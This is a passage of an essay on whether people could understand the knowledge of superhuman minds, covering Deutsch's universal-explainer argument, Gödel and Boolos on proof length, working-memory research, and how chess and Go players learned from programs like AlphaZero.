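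Turing's proof was about symbols on a tape. To conclude from it that people are universal explainers, Deutsch has to assume that understanding is a computation, and that a person whose brain ran the right computation would understand what the alien understands. Many scientists accept the first assumption, though nobody has proved it. The second is much more doubtful. A laptop that emulates an old games console can play the console's games, but the laptop's spreadsheet works exactly as it did before. Similarly, if somebody simulated an alien mathematician with pencil and paper, the alien's concepts would be in the patterns on the paper, and the person would need to know only which rule to apply next, like the man in Searle's Chinese Room.

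Several commenters on the forum post make this objection. One says that with an endless notebook he could compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows very fast, without being able to explain the result to himself. Another correctly replies that Deutsch distinguishes universal computation from universal explanation. But then Deutsch needs a separate argument that people are universal explainers.

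One of his own examples shows why. He tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons, and that this would create a person in deficient hardware. If he is right, we would still not say that apes can understand quantum theory. Similarly, even if a human brain could run an alien's mind, that would not mean people can understand what the alien understands.

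Deutsch has a separate argument, based on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch infers that all thinking beings must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. Even if they do, some might be less able to use that method than others, and so never reach some of the explanations that others can.

Rees suggested only that other minds might have explanations that we cannot grasp. Chimpanzees are already in that position with human explanations, and there is nothing supernatural about it. The charge of supernaturalism is fair against someone who explains thunder by appealing to an incomprehensible cause, but Rees was not trying to explain anything.

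### A lifetime for one second

A laptop can perform a billion simple operations in a second. A person who performed one operation a second, eight hours a day, would need 95 years to do the same work. If she made one mistake in every ten thousand operations, she would make about 100,000 mistakes.

The mistakes are the easier problem. If three people performed every operation independently and used the majority answer, probably no more than about thirty mistakes would remain. With five people, there would probably be none. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which would be false if they all misread the same rule.

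Deutsch acknowledges to Patel that they will both probably be dead in a hundred years, and that some problems about finding the shortest route between many cities would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He proposes speeding up human thought with the same technology that makes machines fast. That might work, but people with such enhancements would no longer be baseline humans. A commenter on the forum post says that a future version of himself with a much better brain might understand anything, but could not come back and explain it to his present self.

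Greater speed would not always be enough. Logicians have found conclusions that a mind could never reach with the concepts it has, however fast it worked, but could reach easily with a different concept.

### How richer concepts shorten proofs

*First-order* logic lets us make statements about all objects of some kind, such as numbers. *Second-order* logic also lets us make statements about all properties of those objects, or all collections of them. Third-order logic adds properties of properties, and so on. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that each step up makes some proofs enormously shorter.

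*Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) states the result, now known as Gödel's speed-up theorem, for systems of arithmetic. The theorem covers any rule for computing one whole number from another, such as raising 10 to the power of the starting number. For each such rule, there are infinitely many statements, provable at both levels, whose shortest lower-level proof is longer than the number the rule gives when applied to the length of their shortest higher-level proof.

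For example, if one of these statements has a 1,000-line proof at the higher level, its proof at the lower level has more than 10^1000 lines. According to Gödel, moving up a level shortens infinitely many existing proofs in this way, and also makes it possible to prove some statements that the lower level cannot prove.

A statement about its own proofs shows how this can happen. Peano arithmetic is the usual set of first-order axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. The statement is "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex symbols". If such a proof existed, the statement would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove it false by checking the proof. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true and has no short proof in it. It does have a long proof, which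 checks every shorter string of symbols and shows that none of them proves the statement. Our argument is short because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove.

### Boolos' curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave an example that does not refer to itself. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out its five premises, which hold for every n and x:

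1. f(n, 1) = s1
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
4. D1
5. If Dx, then Dsx.

The conclusion is that D is true of f(ssss1, ssss1).

We can read s as "the number after", so that s1 is 2 and ssss1 is 5. D can be any property. Premises 4 and 5 are that 1 has the property and that whenever a number has it, the next number does too. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has it, which seems obvious.

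But f grows extraordinarily fast. f(1, x) is 2x, and f(2, x) is 2 to the power x. f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger. A tower of just five 2s has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

The simplest first-order proof starts at 1 and applies premise 5 repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos proved that any first-order proof in a standard textbook system contains at least f(4, 4) symbols, and he called writing one out "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" for any conceivable creature or device. In systems that do not allow a proof to establish a lemma and then use it, the number of steps is comparable to f(5, 5).

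The second-order proof takes about a page. Call a collection *inductive* if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains sx. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive collection. It is easy to check that N is itself inductive. Any other inductive collection contains everything in N, by definition. The rest of the proof goes like this:

- f(1, 1) is s1, which is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, so is ssf(1, x), which is f(1, sx) by premise 2. So the values of x for which f(1, x) is in N form an inductive collection, which must contain all of N.
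- Now suppose that, for some n, f(n, x) is in N whenever x is. f(sn, 1) is s1, which is in N. If f(sn, x) is in N, then so is f(n, f(sn, x)), which is f(sn, sx) by premise 3. So f(sn, x) is also in N whenever x is.
- The values of n for which this works therefore form an inductive collection too. It contains all of N, including ssss1, so f(ssss1, ssss1) is in N.
- By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive collection. So f(ssss1, ssss1) has property D.

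The proof depends on the definition of N and never calculates f(5, 5). That definition refers to every inductive collection, which first-order logic cannot express using only the vocabulary of the premises. Adding axioms about sets would keep the proof in first-order logic, but that would be another way of supplying the missing concept.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos' problem to higher-order theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules and can express the definition of N. The programs could not solve it unaided. The researchers then gave them two definitions, one of an inductive collection and one stating that f(x, y) belongs to every such collection. These definitions were only abbreviations and added no new facts, but with them several programs found a short proof and worked out the necessary lemmas themselves.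 Combining the two definitions into one made the programs even faster, and one called E found a proof in a few milliseconds. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report that such provers still generally fail to introduce the definitions they need.

Concepts matter even when the numbers are modest. Ketland imagines 100 people in a room who each live in one of the 99 houses on a street. At least two of them must share a house, and anyone who can count sees this immediately. The argument can also be written in first-order logic without numbers, where "at least a hundred people" can be expressed as "whichever 99 things we pick, somebody in the room is none of them." Ketland estimates that the shortest proof of this version would probably have more than 100 million symbols.

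Boolos concluded that standard first-order systems are a poor model of how people recognise that a conclusion follows. His example also shows that lacking a concept can put a proof out of reach. A being that could reason only by his first-order rules could never write out a proof of his conclusion, even if it were a trillion times faster than we are and could use all the matter in the universe, while a being with the missing concept could prove it in a page. There may be arguments that are too long for us to write out but short for a mind with a concept we lack. Neither Gödel nor Boolos found such an argument, because people invented both of the systems that each of them compared.

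### Can people acquire the missing concept?

Deutsch's best answer is that people can learn new concepts. He tells Patel that someone from a culture where people think mostly in terms of pride, manliness and fear would have to learn much more than English to understand quantum computers, but could learn what they needed. Boolos' example supports him, since a reader who has never heard of an inductive collection can learn what one is from a single sentence.

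Patel objects that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey and cannot, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, apart from people with brain defects, they could if they acquired the necessary culture. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

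This may be true of many people, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Deutsch can count anyone who learns quantum computing as support, and say that anyone who fails did not want it enough. The history of education is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a concept that nobody could learn would never have got into a textbook.

Deutsch's answer assumes that people can reach the concept they lack from the concepts they already have, and that somebody can do so in a lifetime. Readers could learn "inductive" quickly because they already knew what "every collection" meant. Someone who spoke only a first-order language could not learn that meaning from a definition, because no sentence in the language would express it. They would have to learn it some other way, perhaps as children pick up the plural. English speakers easily understand "Some critics admire only one another", although logicians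 have proved that no first-order sentence about critics and admiration has the same meaning.

People also need to learn the concept from someone who has it, or be lucky enough to discover it themselves. A hint was enough for the theorem provers because their language could already express the definition. A mind that cannot yet express an idea needs more help, and it may not know what to ask for.

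### Understanding as compression

New concepts often help by shortening an argument. Some researchers generalise from this and hold that understanding something means compressing it, which is finding a short description that lets you recover the details. For example, the first million decimal digits of 1/7 would fill a book, but they just repeat 142857, and "1/7" is enough to reproduce them all.

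Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, build a program on this principle. It attempts ARC-AGI-2, a test of fluid reasoning, by searching for the programs that best compress the data. Its score on the public version is modest, about 13%, but it uses only about 30 seconds of computing per task, and people can read every step of its reasoning. A short rule that fits the examples often fits new cases too, and handling new cases is one of the abilities we expect from someone who understands.

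This view implies that some things are beyond every mind. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−9) programs that are at least ten digits shorter. So fewer than one string in 500 can be compressed by ten or more digits. A superhuman mind could memorise the others but could not compress them any more than we can.

The mathematics of compression also makes Deutsch's answer precise. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov and others proved that switching from one universal programming language to another lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. If an alien's theory takes a page in the alien's language, it takes at most a page plus the length of the translator in ours. But the theorem sets no limit on the translator's length, and a person might need many lifetimes to read it.

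How well something compresses doesn't show how long it takes to unpack. Boolos' gigantic first-order proof compresses extremely well, because a few lines of code could print it, given impossible amounts of time and paper. But reading those lines doesn't let anyone follow the proof from beginning to end. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether perfect play by both sides leads to a win or a draw, but people can learn the rules without knowing which.

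A short description does not always help people see why something is true. Case and Danger title one of their own sections "Compression Is Not All You Need". Zagier's proof about sums of two squares is one sentence long, and a teacher would have to make it longer to show where it came from.

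## How much can people hold in mind when they reason?

Zagier's proof fits in one sentence, but a reader still has to keep a collection of triples, an involution and an odd number in mind at once. Psychologists call the system that does this *working memory*. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, suggested that people can hold about seven items, such as unrelated digits. Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the central limit lower, at three to five meaningful items for young adults.

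Part of the gap between seven and four comes from rehearsal. People repeat digits under their breath and group them, as they do with phone numbers. Cowan and Zhijian Chen had volunteers say "the" over and over to keep them from rehearsing. The volunteers recalled about three units from a list, whether each unit was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. Psychologists call a group that takes up one place in memory a *chunk*.

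The number of items people can hold in mind also depends on the type of item. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives estimates of about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes.

Someone reading a new proof has few ready-made chunks, so it matters how well people can form them on the spot. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, showed volunteers up to four sets of three items, such as three colours followed by three shapes. How well people remembered the first set depended on both the number of sets and the number of items. If they had turned each set into a perfect chunk, only the number of sets would have mattered. People seem to group new material quickly but incompletely.

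People may lose the connections between items before they lose the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on lists of words. As the lists got longer, people increasingly confused the right word with another word from the same list, but they rarely chose a word that had not been on it. Oberauer concluded that the limit applies to the links between words and their places. Cowan reanalysed the data in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory* and argued for a limit on words as well. If Oberauer is even partly right, a reader could remember every statement in an argument and still be unable to follow it, because they had forgotten which statements follow from which.

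### Preferences for cakes

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and three colleagues tried to measure how many related things people can consider together. They showed bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics to 30 volunteers, who had to complete a description of each graph. The volunteers were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading data of this kind.

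One topic was cakes. Here are some ratings of my-or-anyone's-guess kind, invented to show what the task involves:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The preference for fresh cakes grows by 3 from chocolate to carrot if the cakes are iced, but by only 1 if they are plain. The difference between these increases, 2, is a three-way interaction because it depends on freshness, flavour and icing together. A fourth variable would double the number of bars to 16, and the question would be how that difference of 2 changes with the new variable. A fifth would double the number of bars again, to 32.

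To keep people from failing simply because there was more to read, the researchers compared one four-way problem with two three-way problems that together had about as many words and bars. People were still significantly slower and less accurate on the four-way problem. On five-way problems they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that their confidence fell too, and that some of them said things like "I just lost track."

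The experiment is good evidence about how many variables people can relate in a single act of thought, and much weaker evidence about what they can work out in stages. The University of Queensland (2005) quotes Halford as concluding that if the world were five-dimensional, "we would not be able to understand it." But the rule for counting a tesseract's corners and edges also works for a five-dimensional cube, which has 32 corners and 80 edges, and anyone who followed the calculation for the tesseract can follow this one.

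Halford's study was also small and used only one kind of display. *Learning to detect patterns in 2 × 2 graphs* reported in 2026 that people learning to spot patterns in two-variable data did better on some patterns with line graphs than with bar graphs. Many of those who saw bar graphs seem to have adopted a wrong rule. A better display might have changed the point at which Halford's volunteers failed.

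### Keeping track of possibilities

Deductive reasoning also gets harder as the number of possibilities grows. Consider this puzzle:

- The plate is to the left of the jug.
- The cup is to the left of the plate.
- The fork is in front of the cup.
- The spoon is in front of the plate.

In 1989, Ruth Byrne and Philip Johnson-Laird found that people made more mistakes on spatial problems when the description allowed two arrangements instead of one. Suppose the jug is to the right of the plate, the cup is to the left of the plate, the fork is in front of the cup, and the spoon is in front of the plate. Is the fork to the left or the right of the spoon? It is to the left, and the cup, plate and jug can be in only that order. If the jug is instead to the left of the plate, the answer is the same, but the cup and the jug could be either way round. The jug's position doesn't affect the answer in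 either version, so somebody who ignored it would find the two equally easy.

Johnson-Laird argues that people reason by imagining the situations that the premises allow. According to *A New Look to a Classic Issue*, he holds that limited working memory leads people to consider as few of these situations as they can. Other psychologists agree that extra possibilities make reasoning harder but explain the difficulty differently. *Going Round in Circles* describes one theory in which people start with one favourite arrangement, and the difficulty depends on how much they would have to change it to find a counterexample.

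People sometimes make mistakes even when there are only two possibilities to consider. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. Suppose also that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Does it follow that she is looking at the TV? Most people say yes, according to *Reasoning about possibilities*, but the right answer is no. The part about Mark may be the true one, and Jane may be kneeling by the fire without looking at the TV. Most readers can see this once somebody points it out, so a high error rate doesn't show that people can't follow the correct reasoning.

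### Chess masters and pencils

People get round these limits partly by learning bigger chunks. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, an intermediate player and a novice. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, the master put about sixteen pieces back in the right places, and the novice about four. When the pieces were in random positions, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and used their glances at the board to work out which pieces they took in as a group. They concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces and had a fairly ordinary memory otherwise. Later researchers found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

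Chase and two other psychologists then had a student known as S.F. practise repeating strings of digits. Over about 230 hours, he went from 7 digits to 79, largely by treating them as running times, but he could still repeat only about six letters. Training on memory tasks may not help much with reasoning either. In *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, people who got better at the memory tasks they practised did not get better at analogies.

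The drawback of chunks is that they hide the relations inside them. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads speed off a dial has only one number to think about, but cannot tell from the dial how it would change if the same journey took twice as long. Similarly, a mathematician who cites a lemma can check the next step easily, but may have to work through the lemma's proof to see why the theorem is true.

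Writing lets people work with a few numbers at a time and leave the rest on the page. In the cake example, four subtractions give the preferences for fresh cakes, two more show how these change with flavour, and one more gives the three-way interaction. With five variables, the same method takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 subtractions. The British statistician Frank Yates published a systematic version in 1937. He listed the results in a standard order and repeatedly wrote down the sums and differences of neighbouring pairs, which gives all the interactions. A careful student using Yates' method can solve a problem that experienced academics could only guess at from a graph, though she might still find it hard to say in plain words what the answer means.

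Diagrams help if they show what people would otherwise have to remember. In 1993 Malcolm Bauer and Johnson-Laird gave people problems about who was in which city. A diagram that used abstract symbols for "or" made no difference, but one that showed the alternatives as gaps to fill in a path raised the share of correct conclusions by about 30 percentage points.

People can also reason better together. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) showed students four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, and asked which they needed to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Of the students working alone, 9% got it right, compared with 75% of groups. In a larger project, though, people usually pass on their conclusions without all their reasons, so their colleagues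 use results without knowing everything that supports them.

The forum post *Draft/WIP* suggests that people can form a new concept only if they can hold all its parts in mind at once, and that whiteboards help only somewhat. If so, some ideas might be too complex for any person to invent. Chunking weakens this argument, because a person who combines four chunks, each made of four smaller ones, is handling sixteen things. But chunking helps only if the idea divides neatly into parts.

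A person with a pencil can get past the limit of four variables by splitting a problem into small steps, but some problems need far too many steps for anyone to finish. Any rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from a list of yes-or-no facts can be split into steps that each combine just two facts or earlier answers. For five facts, a dozen steps are always enough. But Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most rules with *n* facts need at least about 2ⁿ/*n* steps. For 50 facts, that is more than 20 trillion.

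### Brackets for crows, monkeys and children

Comparing people with other animals might show whether human reasoning differs in kind or only in degree. One useful task involves nesting, as in "( [ ] )", where the inner pair of brackets closes before the outer one. Proofs can be nested in the same way. A person who supposes one thing and then another has to finish with the second supposition before returning to the first.

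In 2020 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues taught this pattern to rhesus monkeys, American adults and children, and adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Participants learned to touch brackets on a screen in orders such as "{ }" and "{ [ ] }", then saw round and square brackets together for the first time. All the human groups tended to nest the new pairs correctly, and the monkeys did so after extra training.

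Liao and her colleagues repeated the test with two crows. The crows produced a nested order in 80 of 212 trials, or 38%, compared with about 8% expected from random pecking. They did this about as often as the children and more often than the monkeys did before their extra training. With three pairs of brackets, the crows produced a nested order in 43% of trials, although only 6 of the 720 possible orders are nested. They might have opened all the brackets and then looked for the mirror image of the last one still open, but they would still have had to remember the order in which they opened them.

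Unaided people are not very good at nesting either. "The mouse the cat chased ran" is just about readable, but most readers get lost in "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased ran." In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, people practised with sequences nested up to three levels deep, and only about 40% got their first four-level sequence right. On this evidence, the difference between people and crows looks like one of degree. But a person can also learn to cross out matching pairs of brackets from the inside outwards, and then check a whole page of them, however deep the nesting.

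Other tasks suggest a larger difference. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Relational knowledge*, say that the ability to match one structure with another, as people do when they use a map, best distinguishes human thought from that of other animals. Chimpanzees can manage only simple analogies, such as seeing that a small square is to a large square as a small circle is to a large circle.

A difference in how many things a mind can relate at once could also change the kind of reasoning it can do. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things at a time, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. A child has to relate three people to infer that Bob is taller than Peter from the premises that Bob is taller than Tom and Tom is taller than Peter. A mind that could relate only two things could not combine these premises, though it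 might learn the right answer by association, as some animals seem to. Relating three things is enough to combine two answers into a new one, which is all that each of Shannon's steps requires, so a mind that can do this could carry out any of those calculations with enough paper and time.

If this is right, going from relating two variables to relating three matters much more than going from four to ten. A mind that could relate ten variables at once might see the answer to the five-way cake problem immediately. A person would need 31 subtractions to reach it, and could check each one but might never see the whole pattern at once.

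## Can people learn what superhuman game programs know?

In the 1970s, computer programs began to prove which moves were best in chess positions with few pieces left. Even grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, often could not explain why the moves worked. Players have since tried to learn from several kinds of program, and researchers have measured how well they did.

### Working backwards from checkmate

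An *endgame tablebase* lists every position with a small number of pieces, along with the result of perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach it. A program builds the list backwards, starting with every position in which White has checkmated Black. Then it looks for positions from which White can reach one of these in a single move, and marks them as wins in one. Next it looks for positions in which every legal move by Black leads to a position it has already marked, and marks those as lost for Black. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new. After it has done the same for Black's wins, the remaining positions are draws.

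For example, it is checkmate if White has a king on b6 and a rook on h8, and Black has only a king, on b8. If the rook is on h1 instead and it is White's turn, White can move it to h8, so this is a win in one. If the rook is still on h1 but Black's king is on a8 and it is Black's turn, the only legal move is to b8, so Black is lost. If White's king is on c6 in that last position and it is White's turn, White can move the king to b6, so this is a win in two.

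A beginner could check any one of these steps, but the seven-piece tablebases cover more than 400 trillion positions. In *Silicon-based oracles*, the English grandmaster Jon Speelman compares tablebases to the oracles of ancient Greece. He says they now cover all seven-piece endings and, he believes, a few with eight.

The longest win with seven pieces takes 549 moves. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found one with six pieces that takes 262. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé, a strong player, thought a grandmaster would understand the moves of the 262-move win no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. He compared playing through them to being shown the meaning of life in a language he could not read.

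### Michie's human window

The British AI researcher Donald Michie thought that people can understand a method only if it balances memory and calculation. He called the range of methods that people can use the *human window*. A tablebase falls outside this window because it requires an enormous memory, though almost no calculation. A program that knows only the rules of chess and searches every possible continuation falls outside it because it requires too much calculation. Human players remember a few principles, such as keeping the king in front of a pawn they want to promote, and calculate a few moves ahead.

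A player may be able to turn some of a tablebase into principles. In 1977 the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a database built by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, which defended with a rook. Textbooks said the queen should win. Browne had 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He started from a position in which perfect play wins the rook in 31 moves, and failed. The database had moved the rook away from its king, which textbooks advised against. Browne went home to study, tried another 31-move position, and captured the rook on his fiftieth move.

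Two bishops against a knight turned out to be harder. Since 1851 experts had believed that the side with the knight could draw with a particular defence. In 1983 Thompson's database showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight or force checkmate. Michie and his colleagues asked John Roycroft, a leading authority on chess endings, to try to master this one using the database. He studied it at length and learned some of its patterns, but he could not win reliably against perfect defence.

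Another player did learn enough to win a game. At the Linares tournament in 1992, Speelman and the Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman stopped for the day in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared by studying published computer analysis and beat Speelman when they resumed. But his task was easier than Roycroft's, because he could prepare for one position and his opponent was human.

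Researchers also tried to have computers find the principles. They gave programs many positions from a tablebase, and the programs produced decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions about a position that end in a verdict. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. Some later researchers limited each definition to between five and nine rules, based on Miller's estimate of how many items people can hold in mind.

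### What Go players learned

The board game Go has far too many positions for a tablebase. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, instead combined search with a *neural network*, a large system of simple calculations adjusted by training on games. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators because it broke a traditional rule of thumb about how far from the edge to play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

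A year later another version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". That version then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

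Go players nevertheless got better after they began to study with programs of this kind. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a strong Go program, estimated the chance of winning after each human move and after the move it preferred. If KataGo's move gave a 60% chance and the human's gave 57%, the human's move scored 97. Scores changed fairly little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

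Professionals also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game and became much better at judging unfamiliar moves. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

To test whether players had simply memorised KataGo's choices, Shin and colleagues looked at the 60% of human moves that differed from those choices. Those moves had improved too. So had moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line. Memorisation cannot explain all of this, so the players must have learned something they could apply to new positions, even if they could not always put it into words.

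Showing that the programs caused the improvement is harder, since other things changed after 2016. The best evidence comes from another study, described in *Computers and chess masters*. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review reports that in one set of games the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Professionals learned something from the programs but did not come close to matching them.

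Players may have learned from Go programs partly because they can test alternatives to a program's moves. If a player doesn't see why a move is good, they can try a different one, see how the opponent would punish it, and watch the estimated chance of winning fall. This can help them find an explanation even if the program can't give one in words.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, also learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Tom McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in its network. As the network processes a position, each of its many layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers tested whether a simple formula could predict from these numbers whether a position had some feature that human players care about. Simple formulas could predict many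 of these features, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many of the features became predictable during the same period of training in which AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed quickly.

Such a formula shows that the information is present, though AlphaZero might not use it. In a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, DeepMind researchers later tested this by pushing the activations in the direction of a known concept. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles involving that concept, so at least some of these directions affect its moves.

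The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), is mainly about concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with others it had rejected, and looked for a set of weights that would distinguish them.

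As an invented example, suppose that the network represents each position with only three numbers. The continuation AlphaZero chose leads to (5, 2, 1), and one it rejected leads to (1, 2, 3). To score a position, we multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so they favour the chosen continuation. The weights (0, 0, 1) give 1 and 3, so they favour the rejected one. In the layer that the researchers studied most, each position has 16,384 numbers, and the weights had to score the chosen continuation higher than several rejected ones at every step. (If a plan works by preventing something, its score has to be lower instead.) Among the sets of weights that met this condition, the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero, and called it a concept.

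Most of these concepts were of no use for teaching, because they applied to a single position or because people already had them. The researchers filtered them in three ways:

- They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced ones.
- They checked whether a concept was teachable to a program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on others. Positions that illustrated the concept had to help more than random ones did. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
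- They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each concept from patterns in the network's activations, once using AlphaZero's games and once using grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed another 27.1%.

About 17 of every 1,000 concepts that reached the last two filters passed both, so the people in the experiment tried to learn a small, carefully chosen part of what AlphaZero had learned.

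The novelty filter is also weaker than its name suggests, because it shows only that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely use it. In one example, AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board instead of following the obvious plan of attacking Black's king with a rook. In another, it tempts Black into advancing a pawn, and without that advance White's later sacrifice of the queen for a bishop and a knight would lose. Grandmasters know about regrouping and provoking weaknesses, but they had missed these particular combinations. A chess player can follow both explanations.

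### Four grandmasters go back to school

According to the preprint, the four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

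| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three, and fell for two.

This is encouraging, but four people and about a hundred answers are not much evidence. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much chance could affect the average. That standard error seems too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error.

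The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move is wrong, a player might start to look for unnatural moves in general. The researchers admit this possibility but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters equally surprising solutions unrelated to the later puzzles. Some of the new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random.

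There were mistakes in the other direction too. The preprint says that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. In one failure it describes, the concept was to value space and active pieces above an extra pawn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move in the opening round but missed part of the plan behind it. In the last round, the grandmaster rejected the correct pawn advance because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as harmless. The researchers suggest that this concept may need more examples.

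Even when the teaching worked, nobody could define the concept being taught. The researchers describe one concept as using tactical weaknesses for strategic and defensive ends, but they warn that their words may not capture it and admit that it isn't clear exactly what its two example positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied it improved from zero out of four to two out of four, so he or she probably learned something useful. This is an odd kind of understanding by the standards of Hills' list, because the player can handle some new cases, which is usually the harder part, but nobody can yet state the idea in their own words.

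### Rules that help and rules that harm

Michie wanted programs that could explain what they had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the three grades of machine learning he distinguished in 1988. A weak learner gets better at its task. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner can teach it to people, who then perform better than if they had studied the examples alone. By this standard AlphaZero is a weak learner, and Schut and her colleagues had to teach people what it had learned.

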